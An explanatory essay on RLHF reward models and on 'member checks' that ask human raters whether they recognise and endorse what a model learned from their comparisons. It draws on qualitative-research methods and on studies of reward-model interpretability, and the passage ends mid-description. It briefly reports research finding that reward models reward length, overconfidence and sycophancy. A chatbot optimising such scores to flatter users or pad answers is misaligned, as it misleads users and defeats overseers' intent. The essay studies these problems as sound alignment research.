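# Checking whether human raters endorse what reward models learned from their judgments

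## What a reward model learns and what a member check is

A reward model is a program that scores an AI chatbot's answers, and each score predicts how much people would favour that answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called a rater or annotator, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They then repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, using the scores in place of raters' opinions. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

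A member check comes from interview-based social research. After analysing their interviews, researchers take the findings back to the participants and ask whether the findings are right. A member check of a reward model means describing to the raters what the model learned from their choices, then asking whether they recognise it and whether they endorse it.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop a dripping tap. Answer A is five paragraphs long and opens with a warning to shut off the water, while Answer B is three lines long and has no warning. Joan, one of 400 raters on the project, picks A. Many interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points. But according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often reduce the scale to a choice between the two answers before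 training, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Joan probably does this for a living, since Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular chatbots, working from long written instructions.

The reward model itself starts out as a language model. Developers attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a request and an answer into a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

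P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so a single score means nothing on its own, and scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102.

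For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, Joan's choice of A gives a penalty of 0.31; if she had picked B, the penalty would have been 1.31. The program then changes the model's internal numbers little by little to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset.

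This calculation does not use raters' reasons. Joan may have picked A for its warning, but a model that rewards length fits her choice just as well as one that rewards warnings. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives a real example from HelpSteer2, a public set of comparisons in which annotators also wrote down their reasons. A user had typed a sentence of nonsense words, and the annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. The annotator explained that the shorter reply had a dismissive tone because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Most readers would instead guess that the annotator chose the longer reply for its extra detail.

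With enough comparisons, some of this ambiguity goes away because short answers with warnings also appear, but some probably remains. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) argues that two options can differ in thousands of ways, and that the standard training method treats every difference as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

### What predictive accuracy leaves open

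Developers usually test a reward model by keeping some comparisons out of training and measuring its predictive accuracy, the share of those comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts this accuracy at roughly 60 to 75% in the early work on chatbots, where random guessing would give 50%.

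Some of the shortfall arises because raters don't always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each participant was equally likely to choose a given response in both sessions, and the two choices were independent, then, ignoring ties, even a model that knew those probabilities exactly could predict at most 80% of single choices. A model with 70% accuracy would therefore be within 10 points of the best possible score. The sample is small, though, and raters may well be more consistent on other tasks.

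The accuracy figure cannot show which features of an answer the scores depend on. If the long answers in the held-out comparisons are mostly also the ones with warnings, as they were in training, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards warnings will have nearly the same accuracy. Lambert and colleagues add that the figure is unlikely to reveal conflicts between the people whose judgments were pooled.

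Raters do not normally see any of this. Lambert and colleagues observe that developers have historically not released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, and they mention feedback from annotators as one way to compare the results of RLHF with what people intended. In the contracts Lambert describes, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, but the contracts do not provide for sending a model back to the vendor.

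Privacy can also make a member check harder. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 annotators in five countries and aimed for data that nobody could trace to an individual. That protects the annotators but makes it hard to show any of them a finding about their own choices. A finding about the whole group would be easier to return, since the labelling platform could send it to everyone without matching names to choices.

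### The member check

Member checking owes much of its standing to Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, who asked in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985) why anyone should trust findings that rest on interpretation. They proposed four criteria of trustworthiness (credibility, transferability, dependability and confirmability) and recommended the member check as a way to establish credibility. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* (Rolfe, Ramsden and colleagues, 2018) explains credibility as accurate representation of participants' experiences and compares it to internal validity in quantitative research. Member checking is common, though methodologists disagree about how much a participant's agreement can establish.

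A member check can take several forms, depending on what researchers return to participants. They may return a transcript so that a participant can check her own words. They may return their interpretation of one person's interview, in which case Rolfe and colleagues suggest asking, "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?" Or they may return a finding drawn from many interviews and ask participants whether they see themselves or their experiences in it.

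Each form has a counterpart for raters. The transcript corresponds to a log of Joan's choices. Showing her the log would catch misclicks and recording errors, but it would not involve the reward model. An interpretation of one person corresponds to a reward model fitted to Joan's judgments alone, and some researchers do build models of individual raters. The ordinary reward model, though, is an aggregated model, with one set of scores fitted to the pooled judgments of many people. Joan can get back only a finding about a group of 400 raters that includes her.

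So a check on an ordinary reward model has to be the pooled kind, which limits what each rater can confirm. Joan can say whether a description fits her, but she never saw the choices of the other 399, so if it doesn't fit her, she can't tell whether it fits them.

### Four separate questions

Joan can't read the reward model itself, because it is a very large collection of numbers, so she gets a summary of it in words, graphs or examples. Suppose the summary is one sentence, "Raters on this project favoured longer answers." If she is asked whether that is right, her reply is not necessarily a verdict on the model, because the question could be about at least four different things.

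The developer tests whether the model predicts the raters by checking its scores against their choices in held-out comparisons, and might find that they match 70% of the time. This test doesn't use the sentence about longer answers, so the result would be the same if the sentence were nonsense.

Summary faithfulness is whether the summary accurately describes the model. It has to be checked against the model's scores, because raters' opinions can't settle it. To test whether the model rewards length, the developer could pad existing answers with filler and see whether their scores rise. If padding barely changes the scores but deleting the warnings lowers them, the model was rewarding warnings, which long answers tended to contain.

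A summary can include the right features and still leave most of the model unspecified. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract lists of written principles from three sets of comparisons, then applied each list in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose between the answers. In the second, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two procedures chose the same answer 73.4% of the time, or 78.4% with a sharper set of principles. A rater who approved such a list would have approved the considerations but no particular way of weighing them, and the weighing is a large part of what a reward model learns.

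Recognition is a rater's judgment that the summary describes how she or her group actually judged. Joan is the person to ask about this. Suppose she says she was looking for warnings and never went by length. Her answer alone doesn't show why her account differs from the summary. The summary may misdescribe the model, or it may be accurate and the model may have picked up the wrong feature. Most of the other raters may have gone by length, or Joan may be mistaken about what swayed her.

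Endorsement is Joan's judgment that answers ought to be scored the way the summary describes. She can recognise a rule without endorsing it. For example, she might say that raters favoured long answers because they looked thorough at the end of a shift, but that a chatbot shouldn't learn that preference from them. Lambert and colleagues note that raters generally receive detailed guidance on which styles and values to prioritise, so Joan might also recognise a rule she applied because of her instructions and think it a bad one. Raters can also endorse a rule their choices did not follow, since almost anyone would endorse "accurate answers should win".

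How much Joan's endorsement should count depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three. If raters extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, a designer who disagrees with Joan can overrule her. If her judgments are evidence about whether an answer is harmful or what her community believes, her objection gives the designer some reason to reconsider. If raters have authority of their own, her objection counts whether or not it persuades the designer.

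### The evidence so far

No published study appears to have shown raters what a language-model reward model learned from their comparisons. Some studies come close but fall short in different ways.

The nearest precedent is a pair of experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each participant made 20 choices. In some groups, each choice came with three plainly worded guesses about the person's tastes on named dimensions such as emotional depth. Some of these groups could affirm or remove the guesses, and others could re-grade them on a five-step scale. Software then fitted two models to each person, one with this feedback and one without it, and showed the person both profiles.

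In all four groups that gave feedback, participants on average preferred the profile that used it. In three of the groups, the feedback also raised predictive accuracy, by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points. In the fourth, where participants affirmed or removed guesses about films, accuracy changed by −0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, yet the preference for the profile was the second strongest of the four. People may like a profile partly because they see their own corrections in it. The comparison is a little loose, because the accuracy figures come from models refitted with better settings than those behind the profiles participants saw. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to treat approval as a sign of accuracy.

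It is hard to say how far this carries over to Joan's case. Each profile described one person, who saw it minutes after making the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried their method on chatbot answers, but didn't show anyone the results. The dimensions it found there, including conciseness and structure, captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

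Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, included the check in the process of building the reward model. Their 30 participants commented on the behaviour of a simulated apple-picker or on the choices of a self-driving car. A language model guessed which features each person was using to judge and suggested others, and the person replied. The whole conversation then served as that person's reward model. It was 9 to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. This comparison tests the dialogue as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of showing people the guesses. Participants were also helping to build the model as they answered, rather than checking a finished one.

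Other researchers have had people judge descriptions of other people's preferences. Bell and colleagues drew up a list of principles from annotators' written reasons and a survey on AI values, then recruited 101 new people to assess them. Of the 51 who compared whole lists, 41 personally preferred this list to one inferred from choices alone, but they could not know whether it described the original annotators. Bell and colleagues advise developers to verify such a list with the people it affects before using it. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers sorted 6,501 records from a public preference dataset by the human values they found in them. They agreed closely on a trial batch of 200, which shows that the categories were usable but not whether the dataset's raters would have accepted them.

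Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, show a limit of having someone other than the user check inferences about that user. They had a language model infer lasting traits of real users from their chats, and hired annotators to accept or reject each trait. Of the traits that annotators marked uncertain, 53.9% were inferred from too little evidence. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that the user "is learning French". An annotator can only say that the chat doesn't support this, whereas the user would know whether it's true. The researchers had no easy way to ask users, because the chats came from a public collection that identifies people only by scrambled IP addresses.

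## What a participant's agreement can establish

Interview research suggests that a developer who sends raters a summary of a reward model will mostly get agreement or no reply. How useful that agreement is depends on what the developer wanted to find out, and qualitative researchers use member checks for quite different purposes.

### Deciding what the check is for

In a 2017 review of published member checks, Thomas sorted them by the purpose of the research. Some researchers want a theory that holds beyond the people they interviewed. Others want to represent those people's views, involve them in the research, or bring about change. Thomas thought member checks were unlikely to be relevant to theory-building, but possibly justifiable for the other purposes.

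A developer who wants only a good predictor can test the model on held-out comparisons without asking raters what they think of it. A member check becomes relevant when the developer also claims that the model represents what raters value, because raters like Joan may be able to confirm or dispute that claim.

The purpose of a check also determines how to treat disagreement. For *From member checking to collaborative reflection*, researchers interviewed clinicians about a plain-language summary of a study the clinicians had taken part in. The researchers wanted scrutiny and advice on using the results, and had decided beforehand not to change them. Koelsch (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the member check interview*, argues that researchers can use a check to encourage change in participants as well as to represent them accurately, and that they shouldn't expect participants' views to stay fixed.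 Under that approach, "I wouldn't choose that way any more" is a welcome reply. For a developer trying to learn how Joan judged last March, the same reply is a complication because it describes how she would judge now.

A developer should probably decide early whether to ask raters if they judged this way (recognition) or if a chatbot should learn this (endorsement), and what it would do about a "no" in each case. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, warn that researchers who have neither the resources nor the willingness to redo an analysis risk wasting participants' time.

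### What participants have sent back

Birt and colleagues also ran one of the better-documented checks of a pooled finding. They had interviewed 63 people newly diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, about how they noticed the problem and when they sought help. They wrote up the themes in a four-page report with anonymous quotations and blank spaces for comments. Before posting it, they asked specialist nurses whether each person was well enough to receive it. Two people had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses weren't sure of the addresses of four more. Of the 50 people sent the report, 28 (56%) returned it, and younger participants were less likely to reply.

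The covering letter described the results as interim and asked whether participants would like to change anything. Even so, only a couple of participants disagreed, and only with two statements. One was that people sometimes think a change in their skin is not serious enough for a doctor, and a participant replied "not in my case". Birt and colleagues had planned to re-analyse any theme that participants did not recognise, and concluded that they didn't need to.

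A patient who says "not in my case" doesn't contradict a finding about what people sometimes think, because the finding can be true of most patients without being true of this one. Similarly, if Joan said "that's not me" about a summary of 400 raters, the summary could still be accurate, and a developer who counted her answer as evidence against it would be misreading her.

Other checks produced no corrections. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change in an adolescent eating disorder Day Program*, White, Dawson and colleagues (2025) emailed a short summary of their results to the 12 clinicians they had interviewed. Ten replied that it matched their experience and suggested no changes, and two didn't reply. But two of the 12, including the clinicians' team leader, were also principal investigators on the study. If both replied, two of the ten confirmations came from people who had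 helped produce the findings. The other clinicians were commenting on work by their own team leader.

Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up*, read a similar result more cautiously. They interviewed 17 health professionals in Dubai about voicing concerns at work, then contacted all 17 with brief summaries of their interpretations. Nobody requested an amendment, but the researchers expressly declined to treat this as agreement. Their caution makes sense because some participants, mostly junior doctors, had described speaking up as a threat to their professional survival. People who fear speaking up to their seniors may not object to a researcher's summary either, particularly when the researcher works in the same health system.

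Participants responded most warmly to a check on findings about individuals. Peek, Luijkx and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors*, followed 33 Dutch people aged 70 or over through three rounds of home interviews. The researchers posted each person a written summary after every interview, and on one occasion a participant felt that they had misinterpreted her. A year after the last round, they offered another visit just to discuss their interpretations. Twenty-five people took part; of the other eight, three were ill, three had died and two were out of contact, so apparently nobody refused. Participants "recognized themselves very well", but the descriptions were of their own habits. The equivalent for Joan would be checking a model fitted to her choices alone.

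Some researchers did get substantial disagreement. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, presented preliminary findings to four of the five software engineers they had interviewed about supervising AI-written code. The engineers confirmed some claims and qualified or contradicted others. Several examples and reframings in the published paper come from that session. Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, held 18 sessions with 88 people in and around a national park in Vietnam. Their earlier interviews had covered pressures that might push local people towards illegal activity in the park. In the village sessions, they showed participants pictures of these pressures, ordered by how often each had come up in the interviews, and asked them to re-rank the pictures by importance. Participants changed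 the order and added examples that the interviews had missed.

Talking to participants instead of writing to them by post doesn't seem to be enough to bring out disagreement, since Peek and colleagues also talked to people face to face and heard almost none. The difference in Vietnam may be that participants had a task, and moving a picture up a list is easier than telling a visiting researcher that she is wrong. Rakowski and colleagues credit the pictures, the trust built over repeated visits, and the Vietnamese assistants who led the sessions. With so few studies, on such different subjects, the explanation based on the task is little more than a guess.

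It is also unclear what the re-ranking established. Of the 88 participants, 52 were new to the study. Asking how important a topic is also differs from counting how often it comes up. Authorities had been present during earlier fieldwork, which probably discouraged frank answers. So the new order could reflect different people, a different question or greater candour. Rakowski and colleagues favour candour, and treat the two orders as complementary. They count both confirmations and disagreements from participants as strengthening the findings. Those may be sensible readings of this case, but a check can't reveal a bad finding if every possible reply raises confidence.

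Participants pay less attention to long documents. In *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*, Lane and Bourdo (2026) describe a year-long study of a school, after which Lane sent each participant a write-up of their own interviews, usually more than 20 pages long. He seldom heard back, and he admits that when he sends people these documents he secretly hopes they won't read them. Only Bourdo, the school's principal, asked for the full case study, which she read within hours. Some months later she corrected a few minor facts and accepted the findings, including unflattering passages about her leadership. She is hardly a typical participant, since she went on to co-write the article.

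Sometimes it makes sense not to go back to the same people. Harding, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Because my brain isn't as active as it should be*, interviewed 20 people with a rare dementia that mainly affects vision, along with 20 family carers. They worried that participants might misremember what they had said, or might have changed their views as the disease progressed, so they instead presented the findings to two support groups for the same condition. Both groups broadly agreed that the themes fitted their own experience. This is decent evidence that the themes apply to people with the condition, but it can't show that the researchers understood the original 40 participants. A developer whose raters have left the project would face the same trade-off, and raters who have stayed may not remember much about comparisons they made months ago.

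The published record probably understates disagreement. According to *Developing Rigor in Qualitative Research*, a review of methods in sport and exercise psychology, the share of the field's qualitative studies using member checking rose from 21% in the 1990s to 50.3% in 2000–2009. Yet it was "nigh on impossible" to find a paper that disclosed that a participant had disagreed. Participants may nearly always agree, or researchers may leave out awkward replies, and the papers don't show which.

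### Whether agreement validates a finding

Lincoln and Guba called member checks the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility". They help because the same person often collects and interprets the material in an interview study, so her own beliefs can replace what participants meant, and the participants are well placed to notice. Birt and colleagues add that if researchers want their findings to change practice, participants should still be able to see their experiences in the final results.

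Another argument for asking participants whether they agree rests on what researchers owe them. Lane and Bourdo distinguish empirical trustworthiness, which means getting the account right, from relational trustworthiness, which means protecting people who made themselves vulnerable by taking part. In Vietnam, some villagers, park employees and staff of conservation groups told Rakowski and colleagues that no researchers had come back with results before. A participant can deserve a hearing for these reasons even if she is a poor judge of the analysis.

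Critics doubt that a participant is a good judge of a study's findings. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, reject member checking as a gold standard. They argue that participants are often badly prepared to judge findings that researchers have anonymised, pooled and stripped of context. The methodologist Janice Morse, whom Lane and Bourdo discuss, would discourage the practice entirely because she thinks the researcher's theoretical training ought to outrank the participant's opinion of the analysis. Rakowski and colleagues mention a related point from anthropology, that belonging to a culture doesn't equip someone to analyse it.

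Participants may also agree out of courtesy. Birt and colleagues cite a suggestion by Sue Estroff that patients may accept a researcher's account the way they accept a doctor's decision about treatment. Rakowski and colleagues, drawing on Birt's group and on a review by Motulsky, attribute the rarity of disagreement to hierarchies of authority and education. *Developing Rigor in Qualitative Research* gives a more mundane explanation, that people skim a long document and reply that everything is "100% correct". Participants who feel uneasy may not say "no" outright. Madill and Sullivan (2017) analysed difficult moments in three member checks and found ambivalence as well as open challenge.

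How much a rater's acceptance of a summary tells a developer depends heavily on how readily raters accept wrong summaries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of raters would accept an accurate summary and 85% would accept a wrong one. A developer who starts out thinking the summary is equally likely to be right or wrong should, after one acceptance, put the chance that it is right at 95 / (95 + 85), or about 53%. One rejection instead should move the figure to 5 / (5 + 15), or 25%. If only 30% would accept a wrong summary, an acceptance would raise the chance to 76%. None of the checks described above measured how often raters accept wrong summaries, though experiments with deliberately wrong descriptions can. Ten acceptances also aren't ten independent pieces of evidence if all ten people were being polite.

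The example treats the summary as simply right or wrong about each rater, so it overstates how strongly a rater's rejection counts against a finding pooled across raters.

An analysis can also be right when participants reject it. Birt and colleagues note that people who receive their own transcripts may delete passages that show them in a bad light. Joan might likewise deny going by length, since it sounds lazy. But she might equally be correcting a real mistake, and according to *Developing Rigor in Qualitative Research*, a member check can't show which account is right. The review's deeper objection is that neither researchers nor participants can see social reality free of their own assumptions, so the participant can't serve as an independent standard. Nevedal and colleagues conclude more mildly that such disagreements may reveal several legitimate interpretations and need not mean that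 anyone has made an error.

This objection seems weaker for reward models. An interviewer has mainly what people told her, whereas a developer also has a record of what raters chose and a model that can score any number of test answers. If Joan denies going by length, the developer can look up how often she picked the longer answer when both answers had warnings, provided she judged enough such pairs. The count can show whether length predicted her choices, though not what she was thinking. Even if her denial settles nothing by itself, it gives the developer a specific doubt to test, perhaps one that nobody on the development team would have thought of.

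No one knows whether this would improve reward models in practice. Thomas found "little evidence that member checks improved research findings", even in the field where they are routine. So far, the critics seem right that agreement alone validates very little. The case for asking anyway is that participants occasionally offer specific corrections, as the software engineers did, and that researchers owe it to the people they describe.

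### What a rejection obliges a developer to do

If the raters reject the summary but the developer still likes the model, whether and why the developer should give way depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three possible roles, which are extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority. Steve Coyne's paper doesn't discuss member checks, but each role has fairly clear consequences for them.

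Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They selected raters who agreed with the researchers' own judgments, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. If Joan says that answers shouldn't be scored by length and the designers of such a project disagree, then on Coyne's account they have no reason not to overrule her.

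If a rater doesn't recognize her judgments in the summary, that may mean that the model also missed what the designers wanted. For example, Joan might say that she followed the guidelines and looked for warnings, while the summary describes a preference for length. The designers should look into this, but their reason comes from their own aims, and they could learn much the same by judging a sample of answers themselves. Endorsement carries just as little weight. If all 400 raters approve of rewarding length and the designers don't, the designers should change the model.

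Raters can instead supply evidence about facts. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot's statement about a medication dose is correct. Suppose the raters are pharmacists, and the summary reads "raters favoured answers that state a dose confidently". The pharmacists object that confident answers are no more likely to be correct. The developer can't just overrule them, because ignoring relevant evidence would be irrational. The developer must at least test the reward model, for instance by checking whether it gives high scores to confident answers with wrong doses. The developer may still reject the objection if there is stronger evidence against it.

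The pharmacists' expertise in doses supports their judgment that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. It doesn't cover their own decision-making, so they may be no more reliable than anyone else when they say they never went by confidence. So when raters supply evidence about facts, their refusal to endorse a criterion can deserve more weight than their failure to recognise it as one they used.

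Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether it is offensive for a chatbot to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. Each rater is then like a respondent in a poll. The developer need do very little about one rejection among 400, but if 30% reject the summary, that share is part of what the developer set out to measure. Coyne argues that designers should then preserve the spread of opinion and not use agreement between raters as a test of quality. Dropping the dissenters or reporting only that most raters approved would therefore be a mistake. Non-response also matters more here. If half the raters reply and the younger ones mostly don't, as happened with the melanoma patients, the result may misstate the community's view even if every reply is sincere.

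Raters can also have authority, which doesn't depend on their being right. Coyne compares raters in this role to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers aren't persuaded. He thinks this role suits politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Only a group can have this authority, and it has to be a random or representative sample of the population. The developer probably also has to consent to being bound, if only through the way it sets up the role.

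If those conditions hold and the group rejects the summary, the developer has to change the model or stop using it for that question, even if it predicts the raters' choices very well. The original comparisons came from the same people and presumably carried authority too, but the later verdict should arguably take precedence because raters made the comparisons one at a time, without seeing the overall rule they implied. This argument holds only if the summary is faithful, since otherwise the group has rejected a rule that the model doesn't follow. The developer would therefore need to establish that the summary is faithful before holding the vote. It would also need to fix the voting rule in advance, so that it couldn't choose whichever rule let it keep the model.

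Most paid raters probably don't have anything close to this kind of authority. Nobody picked Joan to represent the public, and she may not know which role she has. Coyne points out that an instruction to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's. If 400 raters resolved that differently, their rejections of a summary will mean different things.

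The roles of evidence and authority are reasonably compatible. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get at the truth and because of how their members were selected. Authority is not compatible with extension, because a company can't select raters for agreeing with its staff, overrule them when they deviate, and then present their approval as a public mandate. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between description and practice misattribution, and warns that it can make responsibility for harm appear to pass from the company to the raters. A member check would make misattribution easier, since "our raters reviewed and endorsed the model" sounds like a transfer of authority even when the company was always free to ignore them.

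Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. An ordinary reward model combines the dimensions into one score, and a summary of the model will tend to combine them too. Suppose the raters reject a statement in the summary that "raters favoured answers without hedging". The designers can overrule them if hedging is a matter of tone, but if it tells users how certain a medical claim is, the designers have to weigh the objection as evidence. The developer would have to ask the raters which kind of hedging they meant.

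## Turning a reward model into a summary raters can judge

Raters can object to a rule about hedging only if someone tells them that the reward model follows it. So the developer has to describe the model to them, and an accurate description can still leave out something that would have changed a rater's mind.

### A true sentence that misleads

Suppose a reward model used only two features of an answer, and the developer knew the exact formula:

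score = 1.2 × accuracy + 0.9 × length

Answer A is 0.5 units more accurate than Answer B, which is worth 0.6 points. B is 1 unit longer, which is worth 0.9 points, so B scores 0.3 higher. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that raters will choose B, the longer and less accurate answer, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%, of the time. B's advantage is greater when the developer uses the scores to train a chatbot, because B gets the higher score every time.

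Suppose the developer tells the raters that "the model rewards accuracy", and Joan and most of the others endorse it. This is true in that the more accurate of two equally long answers always scores higher. But Joan probably took it to mean that the more accurate answer scores higher even when the lengths differ, so she has endorsed something the model doesn't reliably do. Nobody asked her about the trade-off in the formula, where one extra unit of length makes up for a loss of 0.75 units of accuracy (0.9 divided by 1.2).

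How much this matters depends on the answers. If differences in accuracy and length are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, the more accurate answer scores higher in about 80% of pairs. In half of all pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, so it always scores higher. When it is shorter, it scores higher only about 59% of the time.

Real reward models have problems of this sort. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist despite earlier work on them.

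### Weights on named features

If Joan could see the weights 1.2 and 0.9, she could at least ask about the trade-off. Nobody knows the formula of a real reward model, but researchers can estimate a rough one. They label many answers for features such as eloquence, run the reward model on them, and fit a regression that estimates how many points each feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. A developer can then show raters the weights as a list or as graphs. Participants in a food-charity project saw graphs of models of their own decisions.

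In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used this method to separate what developers intend a reward model to learn ("target features") from what it learns by accident ("spoiler features"). They studied a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive tone. The language model GPT-4 Turbo did the labelling.

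Other things being equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that wasn't eloquent. Scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version that OpenAssistant hadn't yet trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered scores by 0.85 points and eloquence raised them by 1.40. So training on the HH-RLHF comparisons moved the model towards what the developers wanted, although eloquence still raised scores.

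The raters can help settle whether the reward for eloquence is an accident. Revel and colleagues classed it as a spoiler because eloquence wasn't one of the values the training was for, but the raters may have cared about good writing. Their choices may also have contributed little to the reward, since the earlier version of the model rewarded eloquence before it was trained on them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models favour different values depending on which language model they started from, even when the source and amount of training data are the same. If Joan says she never went by eloquence, that could be true even if the summary describes the reward model accurately.

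A regression can give weights only to features that someone thought to label. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed list of 13. Each feature's score is the share of pairs in which the preferred text had more of it, minus the share in which the preferred text had less. When people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, the highest-scoring feature was whether a summary kept the intent of the original, at 0.596. If there were no ties, the preferred summary did better on this feature in about 80% of pairs. Oh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write summaries that would deserve ratings from 1 to 5. Length scored 0.978 in that test, so the summaries written to deserve higher ratings were almost always longer.

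That comparison concerns a chatbot's writing, not a reward model, but it shows how much the results depend on which features are listed. If length had been left out, some of its effect would probably have been attributed to "number of facts", another of the 13. Because this method scores each feature separately, it can also attribute part of one feature's effect to the other even when both are listed. A regression separates overlapping features better, though not perfectly. The preference dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted for chatbot answers, such as conciseness and clarity, scored only 0.54 on a measure of independence where 1 means no overlap. Those for films, wines and moral dilemmas scored between 0.84 and 0.90. With as much overlap as the chatbot dimensions had, two reasonable analyses could give raters rather different weights for "conciseness".

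Researchers can have software find the features instead of using a fixed list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the difference between two answers with a few of 32 features, usually about four. A language model wrote a short description of each feature based on five pairs in which it was strong. To check each description, a second language model marked which answer fitted it better in 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions whose marks reliably tracked the feature. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred.

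Some of the results are specific enough for a rater to dispute. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues also used another dataset that included some annotators' written reasons. A language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is encouraging, but nobody asked the annotators whether they recognised the descriptions.

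The features predicted raters' choices less well than an ordinary reward model did, averaging 0.672 against 0.766 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and raters who saw only the features could not comment on the rest.

Both features in the accuracy-and-length example could also have been missing from the summary. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representations they used probably don't capture correctness. They also controlled for length, so it doesn't normally appear among the described features. These choices make sense for studying matters of taste, but a developer who copied them would have to add length back before showing Joan the results.

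A short label can also misdescribe a real pattern. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Raters would probably object to being told "you disliked sustainability", as about 75% of that dataset's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked. "Raters disliked irrelevant advice about sustainability" is fairer to the raters, but a reward model trained on their choices may have learned to penalise any advice about sustainability. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on requests where sustainability is relevant.

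This shows a more general problem with describing the comparisons instead of the model. In the last step of the procedure, the developer can fix this by replacing raters' choices with the reward model's rankings of the same pairs, so that the weights describe the model.

Other researchers look for features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists a feature named "guidance and support", with a weight of +0.00036. The texts that activate it include an offer of further help, but also "Let's talk about it when you have some time. Take care!" A rater who read only the name would be judging something a little different from the feature, and she wouldn't know how to interpret the weight.

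A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for superficial cues in six parts of a benchmark for reward models. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the statistical test. There may have been no superficial cue to find, or the search may have been unable to represent it.

### Written principles

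Raters may find a list of rules easier to judge than a table of weights. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for extracting such a list from raters' comparisons. A language model reads each comparison and the rater's choice, then proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups rules that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the comparisons. The procedure discards rules that don't help predict the raters' choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by how many more choices they get right than wrong, and keeps the top few as the list.

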